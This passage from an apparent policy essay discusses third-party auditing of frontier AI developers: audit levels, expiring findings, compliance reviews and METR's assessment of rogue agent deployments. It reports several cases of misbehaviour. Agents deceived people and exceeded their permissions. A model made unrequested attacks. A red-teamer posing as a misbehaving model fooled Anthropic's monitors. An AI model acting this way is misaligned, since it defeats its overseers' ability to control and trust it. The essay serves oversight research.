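Anthropic's biological-weapons filters were off for contractors for eleven months, a case that shows how the levels would differ. An AAL-1 auditor could read a description of the filters, test the public product, find that the filters worked and never learn about the contractors. An AAL-2 auditor would interview staff and read internal records, and might find the gap. An AAL-4 auditor would be able to rule out that the company was hiding such a gap.

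Brundage and colleagues want audits of frontier AI to start at AAL-1, and the leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon. They say AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet technically or organizationally feasible, and call for research and trials to change that. Until then, no auditor can promise that a determined company hasn't fooled them, but auditors can make this limit clear to readers by stating the level of their audit.

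They also want auditors to examine whole companies. A reviewer who draws a conclusion about a company from one component makes what they call an "abstraction error". The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case had found much the same problem in the company's tests.

#### Audits that expire

Frontier developers change their products constantly, so an audit can go out of date within days. Brundage and colleagues propose that each finding list the conditions it depends on and lapse when any of them stops being true. Gill had described military risk acceptance in much the same way.

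To keep up with releases, auditors would review slow-changing areas such as management and safety culture periodically, do extra reviews after a major release or serious incident, and use automated monitoring for the rest. For example, an auditor might confirm that a filter covers all users, on condition that the list of exempt accounts stays empty. A program could check that list every hour and cancel the finding if anyone has added an account. This would suit short release schedules better than requiring a new report for each release, but it works only for conditions that a computer can check.

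Outside testers currently get weeks of access to a model before its release. In the Future of Life Institute's *Survey Responses* (2025), one company reported that the longest continuous access it had given an evaluator was more than three weeks, and another reported more than two. That is enough time to run a set of tests, but METR and Anthropic spent ten weeks on a single sabotage report.

The proposal has many supporters, including staff of METR, GovAI and several universities, though according to the paper, its listed authors don't necessarily endorse every claim. Some of them work for organizations that test or insure AI systems and could gain from a larger auditing market. That is a reason to examine who would pay, but it doesn't weaken the point about stating assumptions.

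### Checking a company against its own rules

A narrower kind of review checks only whether a company followed its own safety framework. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, published by GovAI, examines how outsiders could conduct such a review. The Illinois audit is largely this kind of review, and Anthropic already hires outsiders about once a year to check its main procedures.

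Checking whether a company followed its own safety framework is much easier than judging whether a model is safe. OpenAI's framework, for example, says that when a model reaches the Critical level, the company will halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. On August 6, 2026, OpenAI decided that it couldn't rule out that level for Astra. A compliance reviewer could read the training logs to see what stopped that week, ask for the document that set the standard, and find out who approved it and when. The public still doesn't know these details, and a reviewer could establish them without judging whether Astra was dangerous.

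Such reviews can make companies more likely to keep their promises, and can reassure both employees and outsiders. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews* also lists drawbacks, including security risks, expense and damage to a company's reputation. Reputational damage is a weak objection when it comes from an accurate finding that the company broke its promises. The paper describes minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive versions, which differ in matters such as who does the review, what they see, how much they publish and how the findings affect releases.

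The serious weakness of compliance review is that a company can pass by promising less. After Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026, a reviewer could no longer fault it for breaking that commitment. Fining companies for breaking their own frameworks also gives their lawyers a reason to add vague phrases like "as appropriate". Illinois tries to limit this by requiring companies to publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

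Somebody therefore has to judge the safety frameworks themselves. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed those of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in other dangerous industries. The criteria cover how a company finds, analyzes and reduces risks, and how it governs that process. No law requires a company to score well on them, but they show that outsiders could agree on what a framework should contain without first agreeing on how to measure a model's danger.

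### Repeating a test or designing another one

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, separates two jobs that an outside assessor can do. In a confirmatory assessment, the assessor checks the developer's own work. In what the Forum calls a robustness assessment, the assessor tests the model with methods of their own choosing. (Developers also hire outsiders simply as extra expert staff, which isn't really a review.)

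An assessor can check a developer's work by rerunning its tests, by asking whether the tests measure the right thing, or by following the whole argument from evidence to conclusion. METR did the third with Anthropic's risk reports. The Forum acknowledges that each method misses some problems. An assessor who examines only a test's design won't notice that the developer ran it incorrectly, and one who reads the documents learns how the safeguards are supposed to work, but they may not work that way in practice.

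OpenAI found that Astra never tried to attack the systems around it, but the UK AI Security Institute designed a different test and found that Astra did make attacks nobody had requested. If OpenAI had run 300 tests and an outsider had repeated them all with the same result, the rule of three would have lowered the upper bound on the rate of attacks from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. Repeating the tests would have made everyone more confident, but they would still have been wrong about how Astra behaves in other settings.

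Confirmation is still useful because it is quicker, catches honest mistakes, and can show that a claim goes further than its evidence. It also suits a model far below any danger threshold. But when a company relies on a test to release a model that might be dangerous, outsiders should run tests that the company didn't choose.

The Forum correctly says that few organizations can do rigorous outside assessments, and that different assessors' results are hard to compare without technical standards. METR and others have started working on standards, and METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) mentions one called AEF-1, which covers the independence, access and openness of outside evaluations. An assessor doesn't need an industry standard to show that a model attacked something it shouldn't have. Standards matter more when the result is reassuring, because readers then need to know how thoroughly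 the assessor looked for problems.

The Forum also prefers to let developers choose when to bring in assessors and how deep the assessments go. Its members are developers, so they have an interest in keeping that choice.

### METR's report on four companies

In nearly all of these arrangements, the company writes the safety argument and an outsider comments on it. METR instead wrote its own assessment, published in May 2026, of whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could escape the companies' control.

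METR asked whether the agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that run on their own without human knowledge or permission. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, such as how their staff used the models. METR then separately assessed what the agents could do, whether they would try to do harm, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them.

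METR tested the agents' ability with six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. When progress was easy to verify, agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They did much worse at tasks that required strategic judgment, stealth or predicting an opponent's moves.

To assess the agents' motives, METR collected incidents from public reports, private reports from the companies and its own tests. Agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the tasks or appear to have finished them. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent did something egregious to gain long-term power. It gave little weight to benchmarks of bad intentions or staged demonstrations of misalignment, which is sensible because models may recognize a test.

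To test Anthropic's safeguards, a METR researcher spent several weeks working inside the company and playing the part of a misbehaving model. With modest effort, the researcher disabled or fooled the software that monitors Anthropic's agents. But the researcher had planned this in private notes, and monitors able to read those notes would have caught the plan almost immediately. Current models do their hardest reasoning in text that monitors can read, so METR concluded that fooling the monitors would be very hard for them.

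Put together, METR's findings were:

- The agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment.
- They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company, or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down.
- Sturdier rogue deployments would become substantially more plausible within months.

This argument is better constructed than most of the companies' own. It sets limits on a danger without claiming the danger is absent, and it has an expiry date. METR also thinks that assessing a company periodically is more promising than assessing one model when it goes on sale, at least for misalignment. Periodic assessments would cover models that staff use internally for months before any release, and their timing would no longer depend on the launch date.

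METR's conclusions have several weak points. They depend heavily on monitors that read the models' reasoning, and METR relied partly on the companies' statements that they hadn't deliberately trained that reasoning to look legible. In 2025, Anthropic had given METR an answer about similar training pressure that turned out to need correcting. METR tested the monitors from the inside at only one of the four companies. The claim about hiding from an active investigation also assumes that someone has a reason to start one.

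OpenAI's agents had permission to run when they attacked Hugging Face in July, so they weren't a rogue deployment in METR's strict sense, but they organized the attack without OpenAI's knowledge. METR's warning about the months ahead looks right in hindsight. The incident also shows that a strong monitor helps little on runs it doesn't cover.

In an update for its donors, METR calls its report the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic AI risk to date. That may be right, since there are few others. But when an outside reviewer writes the safety argument, someone else has to look for reasons it could be wrong. Also, no company executive had to sign for the risks METR described.

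METR doesn't accept payment for its assessments, although AI companies have given it free access and computing credits, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. This removes the incentive to go easy on a company to keep earning its fees. But METR still needs companies to grant it access for future assessments, and it could lose that access after a harsh report. Donations are also a limited source of funding for reviewing a whole industry every few months.

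### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside reviewers who rely on short visits and document requests need to know what to ask for. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI's report *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (September 2026).

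Anthropic has gone further since then. Six METR staff have worked there since October and are free to publish. OpenAI has agreed to short assessments by four organizations, which hardly count as embedding outside staff.

The National Academies had warned that software checkers embedded in development teams come under peer pressure. METR's staff should find it easier to object because they answer to METR, not to the developers' managers, but people who work closely with a team for six months do start to adopt its views. It would help to rotate the evaluators and to have colleagues who stay outside the developer read their conclusions.

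Evaluators with an employee's access can notice things no document mentions. They could ask which training runs the monitors don't cover, or look up which users have the filters switched off. OpenAI and Anthropic left these gaps open in 2025 and 2026. But the pledges give the evaluators no say over a release, and a company can withdraw access that it granted voluntarily.

### An auditor of auditors

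If private firms do most of the reviewing, someone has to catch those that sign off without reading what they review. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which has overseen the auditors of American public companies since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. The new body would write standards for AI auditors, subject to final government approval, and could revoke bad auditors' accreditation.

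Oversight of auditors would make it riskier for them to write soft reports to please clients. Suppose an auditor earns $2 million a year from a developer and $20 million from all its other work. Without oversight, a harsh report might cost the auditor the developer's $2 million, while a soft one would cost it nothing. If there were a 20 percent chance that inspectors would discover a soft report and revoke the auditor's accreditation, the soft report would have an expected cost of $4.4 million a year, which is 20 percent of the auditor's total income and more than the developer pays. Inspections would have to be good enough to create that 20 percent chance.

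Brundage and colleagues also want companies to disclose their financial ties with auditors, use standard terms so that they can't shop for a lenient auditor, and observe waiting periods when people move between auditing and industry. They think others should urgently explore ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. For example, each developer could pay into a common fund, and the oversight body could assign the auditor. Illinois already charges large developers for the cost of running its law, so such a fee would have a precedent there.

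This approach comes from finance. The public body would inspect the auditors' work rather than the AI systems themselves, and the developer would still decide whether to release a model. The Pentagon's test director, by contrast, approves the test plan before a trial begins and reports on the weapon itself. An AI body with similar powers could have told OpenAI to test Astra in scenarios other than the company's own before September 3.

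Such a body would need its own experts, in a field where companies pay far more than governments do. An administration can also cut specialist staff quickly, as happened at the Pentagon's test office. An overseer of private auditors would need fewer people. It could start by overseeing the firms that do the first Illinois audits in 2028, if it exists by then.
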